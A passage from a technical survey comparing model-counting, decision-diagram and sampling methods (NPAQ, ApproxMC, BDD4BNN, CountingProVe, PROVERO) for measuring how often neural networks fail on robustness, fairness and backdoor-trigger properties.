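3. Add an output neuron that fires when all the clause neurons fire.
4. Count the inputs on which the output neuron fires and all copies of the same variable agree.

For the chain formula, this network has ten inputs, five clause neurons and one output neuron, and the count is 21. Without the requirement in step 4 that copies agree, the inputs to each clause could be set independently of the other clauses, and the count would be 3⁵ = 243.

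In the worst case, both exact and approximate counting are at least as hard for binarized networks as for CNF formulas, but a trained network may be easier to analyse than one built to encode a hard formula.

The same idea is also used to test verification tools. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one of the competition's benchmarks consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, turned into networks. The organisers know the correct answer for each network in advance, so a wrong verdict exposes a bug in the tool. Because the networks take real-valued inputs between 0 and 1, they need two hidden neurons per variable to handle values other than 0 and 1, in addition to one per clause.

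### What NPAQ measured

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 networks, each with one to three hidden layers of 20 to 200 neurons and between 4,692 and 53,010 parameters. Some classified handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, shrunk from 28 × 28 greyscale pixels to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. Others used 66 bits of census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

The networks and properties gave 1,056 formulas. NPAQ passed them to ApproxMC3 with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, on one processor core with 4 GB of memory and a limit of 24 hours per formula. ApproxMC3 finished 1,025 of the formulas, or 97.1 per cent, and had finished 93.2 per cent within 12 hours. Of the 31 unfinished formulas, 27 came from the largest type of network. The number of models a formula had made little difference to the running time.

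The robustness experiment used 30 test images with up to five pixels changed. The table shows the average percentage of changed images that got a different label. The last column gives the number of unfinished formulas out of 120.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Accuracy | Up to 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11% | 16% | 17% | 22% | 0 |
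| 50, 20 | 79% | 16% | 22% | 24% | 28% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10% | 15% | 16% | 24% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13% | 16% | 21% | 39% | 22 |

The most accurate network was not the most robust. However, its figure of 39 per cent for five pixels is uncertain because counting finished for only 13 of the 30 formulas, and the other 17 may have very different counts.

An ordinary program could have found these numbers more easily by running the network on every image in the region. There are 5,051 images that differ from a given image in at most two pixels, and about 75 million that differ in exactly five. Running the largest network on all 75 million takes about 4 × 10¹² one-bit multiplications, and a processor can do at least 64 of these at once. The program could therefore find the exact count in minutes, while NPAQ sometimes failed to estimate it in 24 hours. A formula-based counter becomes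 useful when the region is too large to enumerate.

Baluta and colleagues also tested whether retraining on images altered to fool the network made it more robust. In 11 of 16 cases, the retrained network had more failing images within two pixels than the original. The average count always differed from the original by less than a factor of 2. Each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8, so the guarantee alone cannot establish differences this small. The averages also cover only 30 images.

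The trigger and fairness formulas have too many possible inputs to check one by one. For the triggers, 96 pixels were free, which gives 2⁹⁶ images. One network gave the attacker's label to 77.7 per cent of the test images with the trigger, but to only 0.19 per cent of all possible images with it. Baluta and colleagues saved each of 20 attacked networks at three points in training and used both measures to find the version with the most effective trigger. The two measures agreed on the version for 10 of the 20 networks.

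Almost all of the 2⁹⁶ images are random dots that don't resemble any digit, so the second percentage describes inputs that the network will rarely see. An attacker who wants the network to misread real handwriting cares about the first percentage. Weighted counting could give realistic images more weight, but someone would first have to express "realistic" as weights on the pixels. Baluta and colleagues left this for future work.

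In the fairness tests, changing one attribute altered the income prediction for about 19 per cent of all possible people, averaged over four networks and three attributes. The direction of the bias differed between networks. In the network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, changing "female" to "male" raised the prediction for 9.1 per cent of people and lowered it for 2.1 per cent. In the largest network, the same change raised the prediction for 5.8 per cent and lowered it for 10.2 per cent. As with the images, the count gives equal weight to every combination of attributes, including combinations that no real person has.

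The fairness results also allow a check on NPAQ's accuracy. For each network and attribute, NPAQ separately estimated the shares of people whose prediction stayed the same, rose and fell. The true shares add up to 100 per cent, and the 12 sums of the estimates range from 98.4 to 103.1. The errors were therefore probably a few per cent, much smaller than ε = 0.8 allows.

On three fairness formulas, lowering the tolerance ε from 0.8 to 0.1 changed the estimates by less than 10 per cent but increased the running time from about 20 minutes to between 3 and 9 hours.

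### How the counters compare on network formulas

*Model Counting in the Wild* compared six counters on benchmarks that included 417 formulas from NPAQ, with a time limit of one hour per formula. The NPAQ formulas need projection, which SharpSAT-TD and ExactMC do not support, so those two counters were not run on them.

| Counter | Formulas finished (of 417) |
|---|---|
| ApproxMC | 317 |
| GPMC | 249 |
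| D4 | 165 |
| Ganak (2023 version) | 0 |
| Virtual best solver | 329 |

ApproxMC benefits from the small number of input bits. The formulas contain many auxiliary variables, but the input bits determine all of them, and the independent support averaged only about 71 variables. A parity constraint therefore contains about 36 variables on average.

These formulas have high treewidth, which is a problem for exact counters. Shaw and Meel could not estimate it because their tool, FlowCutter, ran out of time, but the structure of a network gives a lower bound. In a fully connected layer, merging each neuron's variables into a single node gives a graph that joins every input to every neuron. With 100 inputs and 100 neurons, this graph has treewidth 100. Merging connected nodes never raises the treewidth, so the formula's treewidth is at least 100, too high for a 2ᵏ bound to be useful.

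GPMC still finished 249 formulas and was the fastest counter on about 200 of them, probably because some of the formulas concern changes to only two or three pixels. Once the search has chosen which pixels to change, all the other variables are fixed, so an exact counter has at most about 167,000 cases to check. Shaw and Meel do not list the results by property, so this explanation is untested.

The time limit mattered more for neural networks than for any other field. ApproxMC took between 1,000 and 3,600 seconds on about 150 of the formulas it solved. With a ten-minute limit, GPMC would have come first. With an hour, the other counters together solved only 12 formulas that ApproxMC did not.

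Ganak probably scored zero for the same reason it failed on the Bayesian networks. In the later tests by Yang and colleagues, Ganak finished 424 of 960 robustness formulas that also came from NPAQ.

### Counting without translating neurons into clauses

Yang and colleagues avoid the millions of auxiliary variables by giving the solver each neuron as a single constraint. The solver tracks how many of each neuron's literals are true and how many have no value yet. In the small neuron above, if y is true and x1 is false, both remaining literals must be true, so the solver immediately sets x2 to true and x3 to false. Their counter, ApproxMC-BNN, combines this reasoning with Gauss–Jordan elimination on the parity constraints.

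Pseudo-Boolean constraints are a halfway form. They compare a weighted sum of bits with a number, so two of them describe the small neuron:

x1 + x2 + (1 − x3) ≥ 2y and x1 + x2 + (1 − x3) ≤ 1 + 2y

Yang and colleagues ran five counters on all 960 formulas, with limits of 5,000 seconds and 4 GB of memory. The approximate counters used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2.

| Counter | Form of each neuron | Formulas finished (of 960) |
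|---|---|---|
| PBCount (exact) | pseudo-Boolean constraints | 0 |
| Ganak | clauses | 424 |
| ApproxMC | clauses | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | pseudo-Boolean constraints | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | one constraint | 868 |

*Towards Projected and Incremental Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (Yang and Meel, 2024) introduced PBCount2, the first exact pseudo-Boolean counter to support projection. It solved at least 1.4 times as many projected problems as its competitors, but the comparison on network formulas used the older PBCount.

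Encoding each neuron as one constraint instead of as clauses affects certificates more than counts. The counter and its certificate checker completed 827 of the 960 formulas within the time limit with one constraint per neuron, but only 41 with clauses. In the clause version, each model listed in a certificate includes a value for every auxiliary variable.

The new format also reduces what the user must trust, because the certified formula now describes the neurons directly. The certificate does not cover the earlier step of converting the trained weights into each neuron's threshold. While building the system, Yang and colleagues found a bug that caused their solver to make incorrect inferences from neurons and that would have been hard to find with ordinary testing.

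### How large the networks are

These advances made counting faster and more trustworthy, but researchers still test it on the networks used in 2019. Yang and colleagues describe networks with hundreds of neurons and a few layers as "toy-sized". Yes-or-no verification works on larger networks, because solvers that treat each neuron as one constraint can handle binarized networks with thousands of neurons. For each of the 960 robustness formulas, Yang and colleagues' solver determined within 75 seconds whether a failing image existed, but their counter had not finished 92 of the formulas after 5,000 seconds.

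Networks with more than one bit per value are harder still. Downing and colleagues built VerQ2, the first counting verifier for quantized networks, whose values are rounded to a fixed number of bits. It goes through the neurons in order and considers whether each one's output is zero, at its maximum or in between. It drops impossible cases, counts the inputs that lead to each remaining combination, and adds up the counts. The number of combinations can triple with each neuron. One of the two Parkinson's networks had a single hidden layer of 60 neurons, and the other had two hidden layers of 15 neurons each.

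ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier from 2015, has about 25 million parameters, nearly 500 times as many as NPAQ's largest network, and large language models have billions or more. At NPAQ's rate of roughly 66 variables per parameter, a binarized ResNet-50 would need a formula with more than 1.5 billion variables. Its input is a colour image of about 1.2 million bits, so a parity constraint that includes each bit with probability one half would contain about 600,000 variables. Even if a counter could handle that formula, the result would apply only to the binarized network, because binarizing changes which inputs a network gets wrong.

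## Other ways to measure how often a learned model fails

Three other approaches avoid NPAQ's translation into clauses. One compiles the network into a decision diagram, another divides the input space using a yes-or-no verifier, and the third runs the network on random inputs.

### Compiling the network into a decision diagram

A network's decision diagram branches on the input bits in a fixed order, and each path ends at the network's answer. Counting takes one pass over the diagram, so building it takes nearly all the computation.

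Andy Shih, Adnan Darwiche and Arthur Choi built such diagrams by learning. Their program proposes a diagram, a SAT solver looks for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree, and the program corrects the diagram. This can take one solver call per node. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, build the diagram directly from the neurons of a binarized network:

1. Write each neuron as a condition that at least k of its n input literals are true, as NPAQ does.
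2. Build a diagram for each condition. It reads the literals in order and keeps track of how many are true, which takes at most k(n − k + 1) nodes. A neuron with 100 inputs and k = 50 needs 2,550.
3. Build a diagram for the input region, such as all images that differ from a given one in at most four pixels.
4. Join the diagrams of the first layer's neurons, keeping only inputs in the region.
5. Compute which outputs the first layer can produce on this region, and use them as the region for the next layer.
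6. Merge the layers by eliminating the variables between them, until one diagram over the input bits remains for each class.

Step 5 makes the method practical. In *Precise quantitative analysis of binarized neural networks*, which extends this work, the program took 0.4 and 1.7 seconds on two networks when up to two pixels could change. Without step 5, it ran out of time or memory on both, with an eight-hour limit and up to 39 parallel workers. The direct construction is also much faster than learning. For a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, and one image with up to five changed pixels, learning took 25,645 seconds and direct construction took 0.09 seconds.

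The same paper compares the method with NPAQ on 360 robustness counts, covering every combination of four networks, 30 images, and limits of two, three and four changed pixels. The diagrams gave exact counts for all 360, while NPAQ finished 294 within the limit of eight hours per count. The table shows average times for the slowest of the three networks with 100 input pixels. The diagram program ran on one core. The averages exclude two of the 30 four-pixel counts, which NPAQ did not finish.

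| Changed pixels | Images in the region | NPAQ | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 5,051 | 478 s | 2 s |
| up to 3 | 166,751 | 2,762 s | 57 s |
| up to 4 | 4,087,976 | 5,197 s | 1,285 s |

Running the network on all four million images takes about a second, which is faster than either method. Running the network on every image was also faster in NPAQ's own robustness tests.

Diagrams become worthwhile for larger images. Zhang and colleagues compiled a network with 784 input pixels and 200 hidden neurons for regions of up to five changed pixels, each containing about 2.4 trillion images. Compiling took an average of 403 seconds per region on one core, whereas running the network on every image in a region would take about a week. With up to six changed pixels, nine of the ten regions finished, in about three hours each.

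Much of the gain comes from working with neurons instead of clauses, as it did for XCount on decision trees. When the developers tried to build diagrams from NPAQ's clauses, all 12 attempts ran out of time. The clauses for one network had 717,590 variables, but building the diagram directly from that network took 0.8 seconds and produced only 2,994 nodes.

The exact counts also provide a check on NPAQ. In the 2021 comparison, only 89 of NPAQ's 115 answers were within the guaranteed factor of 1.8. In the 2023 comparison, all 294 were within 20 per cent of the true count. ApproxMC is usually off by only a few per cent, so the 2021 discrepancy probably arose because the two programs were given different problems.

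Once a diagram is compiled, further queries take little time. Counting the failing images took less than five seconds on average in every group of tests, even where building the diagram had taken 20 minutes, and counting again with new weights on the pixels requires only another pass through the diagram. The diagrams also show which wrong labels the network gives. For example, it labeled most failing images near one picture of a 0 as a 2. For another picture of a 0, the diagram proved that the network gives the same answer for all 268 million images that can be made by changing the 28 pixels in the top row.

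Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use compiled networks to compute expected robustness, the average number of input bits that must change before the label does. They found that two highly accurate networks trained on the same handwritten digits differed greatly in robustness. The paper compiles networks into both SDDs and OBDDs, as does *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023), which first turns each neuron's diagram into a circuit.

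The method fails when most of the input is free. Over all possible inputs, a network with 36 pixels took three hours and needed 153 million nodes, and one with 64 pixels and ten hidden neurons did not finish in eight hours. Even with most pixels fixed, the published tests stop at 25 free pixels, or 34 million images. NPAQ's trigger formulas had 96 free pixels, so a CNF counter can handle regions far too large for these diagrams.

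### Decision trees and forests

Counting is easy for a single decision tree. Every input ends at exactly one leaf, so adding up the inputs that reach each failing leaf gives the number of failing inputs. If the path to a leaf tests 3 of 20 yes-or-no features, 2¹⁷ inputs reach that leaf. If the features are independent and have known probabilities, multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the probability that an input reaches that leaf.

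A forest, which combines the votes of many trees, can be as hard to count as a CNF formula. The chain formula becomes a forest with one small tree per clause and four trees that always vote "no". The tree for (x1 or x2) tests x1, then x2 if x1 is false, and votes "yes" if either is true. A majority of the nine trees votes "yes" only if all five clause trees do, which happens on 21 of the 64 inputs. The same construction works for any CNF formula, so exact counting for forests is #P-hard, and a PAC estimate is at least as hard as SAT.

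### Networks with continuous inputs

Most networks use real numbers instead of single bits. A common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and 0 otherwise. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines the counting problem for such networks. One condition describes the inputs of interest, another describes an unsafe output, and the violation rate is the share of inputs of interest that lead to an unsafe output. Rounding the inputs to a grid makes them countable. In the paper's example, two inputs between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01 give 10,201 points, of which 8,951, or 87.7 per cent, are unsafe.

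"The #DNN-Verification Problem: Counting Unsafe Inputs for Deep Neural Networks" proves that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete by matching the solutions of a 3-SAT formula one to one with the unsafe inputs of a network. The paper's exact algorithm uses an existing yes-or-no verifier.

1. Ask whether the region contains an unsafe input. If not, its violation rate is 0.
2. Ask whether it contains a safe input. If not, its rate is 100 per cent.
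3. Otherwise, cut the region in half and repeat for both halves.
4. Add up the sizes of the fully unsafe parts.

The running time depends on the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, because only regions that the boundary crosses need to be split further. On a grid with 100 steps per input, a typical boundary crosses around 100 cells with two inputs but around 100 million with five. In the tests, networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons took more than three hours with two inputs, and none with five or ten inputs finished within 24 hours.

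The approximate version, CountingProVe, follows only one path through the cuts. It repeatedly samples unsafe inputs, cuts the region at their median along one input variable, and keeps a randomly chosen side. When the region is small enough, it counts the unsafe inputs exactly. It then multiplies that count by 2ˢ, where s is the number of cuts, and divides by 2^β, where β is a small safety margin.

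Each unsafe input remains after s random choices with probability 1/2ˢ, so the average result is the true count divided by 2^β, even if the choices split the unsafe inputs unevenly. By Markov's inequality, a run returns more than the true count with probability at most 1/2^β. MBound's lower bounds rely on the same argument. The lowest of t independent runs exceeds the true count only if every run does, which happens with probability at most 1/2^(βt). For β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 0.8 per cent.

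A second set of runs gives a lower bound on the share of safe inputs, and therefore an upper bound on the violation rate. Each bound holds with probability at least 99.2 per cent, so both hold with probability at least 98.4 per cent. Poor cuts widen the interval but do not invalidate it.

Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. A standard safety property fails for 34 of them. For one of these networks, CountingProVe placed the violation rate between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent after four hours.

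Another way to measure the failing region is to add up the volumes of its pieces. If we fix which ReLU neurons are active, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, so the failing inputs with that pattern form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. An ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and thus up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, although many are impossible. Zhang, Ge and Ma (2020), in *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints*, report that an exact method for computing the volume of a single polytope works well up to about ten dimensions but soon runs out of memory above that.

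### Testing random inputs

The simplest way to estimate a failure rate is to run the network on random inputs and record how often it fails. Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a program tests n inputs that it draws independently. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of failures differs from p by ε or more with probability at most 2 · e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

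n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives 26,492 tests. A larger network makes each test slower, but the number of tests does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible inputs, because each test only records a pass or a fail.

On the ACAS Xu networks, this method is faster than CountingProVe and gives narrower intervals. The 26,492 tests take less than a second and give an interval two percentage points wide with 99 per cent confidence. CountingProVe took four hours per interval, and its intervals, which are also only probabilistic, were 2.4 to 4.6 points wide.

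*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVERO, a tool developed after NPAQ. PROVERO uses sampling to decide whether a failure rate is at most a threshold θ. If it is, PROVERO returns "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ. If the rate is above θ + η, for a chosen margin η, it returns "no" with probability at least 1 − δ.

PROVERO saves tests by trying easier checks first. Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, the margin is 0.1 percentage points and the true rate is 30 per cent. By the paper's formula, estimating the rate precisely enough to compare it directly with the threshold takes 55 million tests. PROVERO first checks whether the rate is clearly below or above the threshold, for example below 3 per cent or above 25 per cent, which takes only 4,246 tests. If neither check succeeds, it tries values closer to the threshold.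 The paper's figure for direct estimation is higher than necessary, since Hoeffding's inequality gives about 10.6 million, so the reported savings of 27 to 687 times are too high.

Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on 38 networks with up to 50 million hidden units, including the standard image classifiers VGG16 and ResNet50. It answered within 2,000 seconds per image and was undecided in fewer than 2 per cent of cases on the five largest networks. ERAN, a leading yes-or-no verifier at the time, timed out on all five. With θ and η both at 0.1 per cent, PROVERO needed about 660,000 tests per image on VGG16.

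### Rare failures

The sample-size formula controls only additive error. If one network fails on one input in a million and another on one in a billion, 26,492 tests will probably find no failure in either. If n tests find no failures, the failure rate is below 4.6/n with 99 per cent confidence, which is 0.017 per cent for 26,492 tests.

Estimating a failure rate p to within a given relative error takes a number of tests proportional to 1/p, because some failures must occur before their frequency can be estimated. One simple method is to test until the tenth failure and divide 10 by the number of tests. This takes 10/p tests on average, and for small p the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of p about 93 per cent of the time.

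The table shows how long this takes for the largest network in NPAQ's tests, assuming one processor core that runs three billion steps per second and does 64 one-bit multiplications in each step. The last column uses the 0.003 seconds per test that PROVERO needed for its five largest networks on a graphics processor.

| Failure rate | Average number of tests | NPAQ's largest network | Large image classifier |
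|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁴ | 3 milliseconds | 30 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | 3 seconds | 8 hours |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 46 minutes | 1 year |
| 10⁻¹² | 10¹³ | 1 month | 950 years |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 90 years | 950,000 years |

NPAQ had a limit of 24 hours per formula. Sampling on one core could measure failure rates down to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ in that time, so a counter saves time only for rarer failures. The rates NPAQ reported were far higher. The lowest in the trigger experiment described earlier was 0.19 per cent, which sampling could estimate to within 1 per cent of its value in about ten seconds.

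*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* argues against sampling on theoretical grounds. If a polynomial number of random tests always gave a PAC estimate, NP would equal RP, the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms solve with one-sided error. The argument is correct, but it concerns the worst case, such as a network that encodes a formula with one model among 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, which any feasible number of random tests would almost certainly miss. It does not apply when the failure rate is known to be above a modest limit, such as one in a million.

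A counter is also useful when inputs are hard to sample. If the inputs of interest are the valid configurations of a product, random bit strings will almost never be valid. A counter can take the product rules and the network as one formula, whereas a tester first needs a program that samples valid configurations, and such programs usually contain a counter. Sampling can never prove that no input in a region fails, but a yes-or-no verifier can do so without counting.

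Importance sampling can measure rarer failures than ordinary sampling can, without needing a formula. It draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common and gives each failure a smaller weight. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer to one in a billion of the prompts that users send. If a tester can generate prompts so that each dangerous one is 1,000 times as likely as in real use, and counts each failure as 1/1,000, the number of tests needed falls by a factor of 1,000. But if the tester's prompts miss a whole type of failure, the estimate will be too low, with no warning. No model counter can replace these tests, since a prompt of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 1,560 bits and the network may have billions of parameters.

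The other refinement splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. A rate of 10⁻¹² can be the product of twelve rates of one in ten, each easy to estimate. Zhang, Ge and Ma describe this method for estimating volumes, where it has a PAC guarantee and runs in polynomial time. The guarantee requires a convex shape, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the set of inputs on which a network fails may not be convex. According to the PROVERO paper, a sampling method for rare network failures by Webb and colleagues lacks the kind of guarantee that PROVERO gives.

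### Which inputs should count

Counting every bit pattern equally gives little information about the inputs a network will receive in use, as the trigger experiment showed. Several methods can make a count more realistic.

Counting only inputs close to a real one, as in the robustness tests, excludes inputs that are just random noise. But the count still weights all changes within that region equally, so the result describes random pixel errors and not, for instance, a rotated digit or one drawn with a thicker pen.

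Weights can make common values count more. If each pixel's weight is how often it is black in real images, the weighted count covers images with the right average darkness at each point. The pixels are still independent, so most of these images won't look like digits. A Bayesian network could represent some of the links between pixels and can be translated into weighted clauses, but the counter then has to handle both the Bayesian network and the learned network in one formula.

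Constraints can exclude impossible inputs. Suppose a personal record stores marital status as seven bits, of which exactly one must be true. Only 7 of the 128 settings are valid, and with five attributes like this, only about one bit pattern in two million is valid. Each attribute's constraint takes 22 clauses. These constraints do not make an unusual person count less than a typical one.

Sampling avoids the problem if the tester can draw realistic inputs directly. PROVERO's guarantee holds for any distribution from which it can take independent samples. The amount of data limits the precision. The 10,000 test images in MNIST determine an error rate to within 1.6 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence, and if a network made no errors on them, its rate could still be as high as 0.046 per cent. A program that generates new images removes this limit, but the measured error rate then applies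 only to the generated images.

None of these remedies accounts for an attacker who searches for failing inputs, because the attacker needs only one. Baluta and colleagues found that the failure rate is still related to how easily attacks succeed. For each image, they measured the largest change at which PROVERO could confirm that at most about 0.1 per cent of nearby images fail. Averaged over the networks, the correlation between this and the smallest change needed to fool the network was 0.86 for PGD, a standard attack, and 0.84 for C&W, another attack. The correlations were lower for some networks, such as the image classifier Inception-v3 (0.58 and 0.49).
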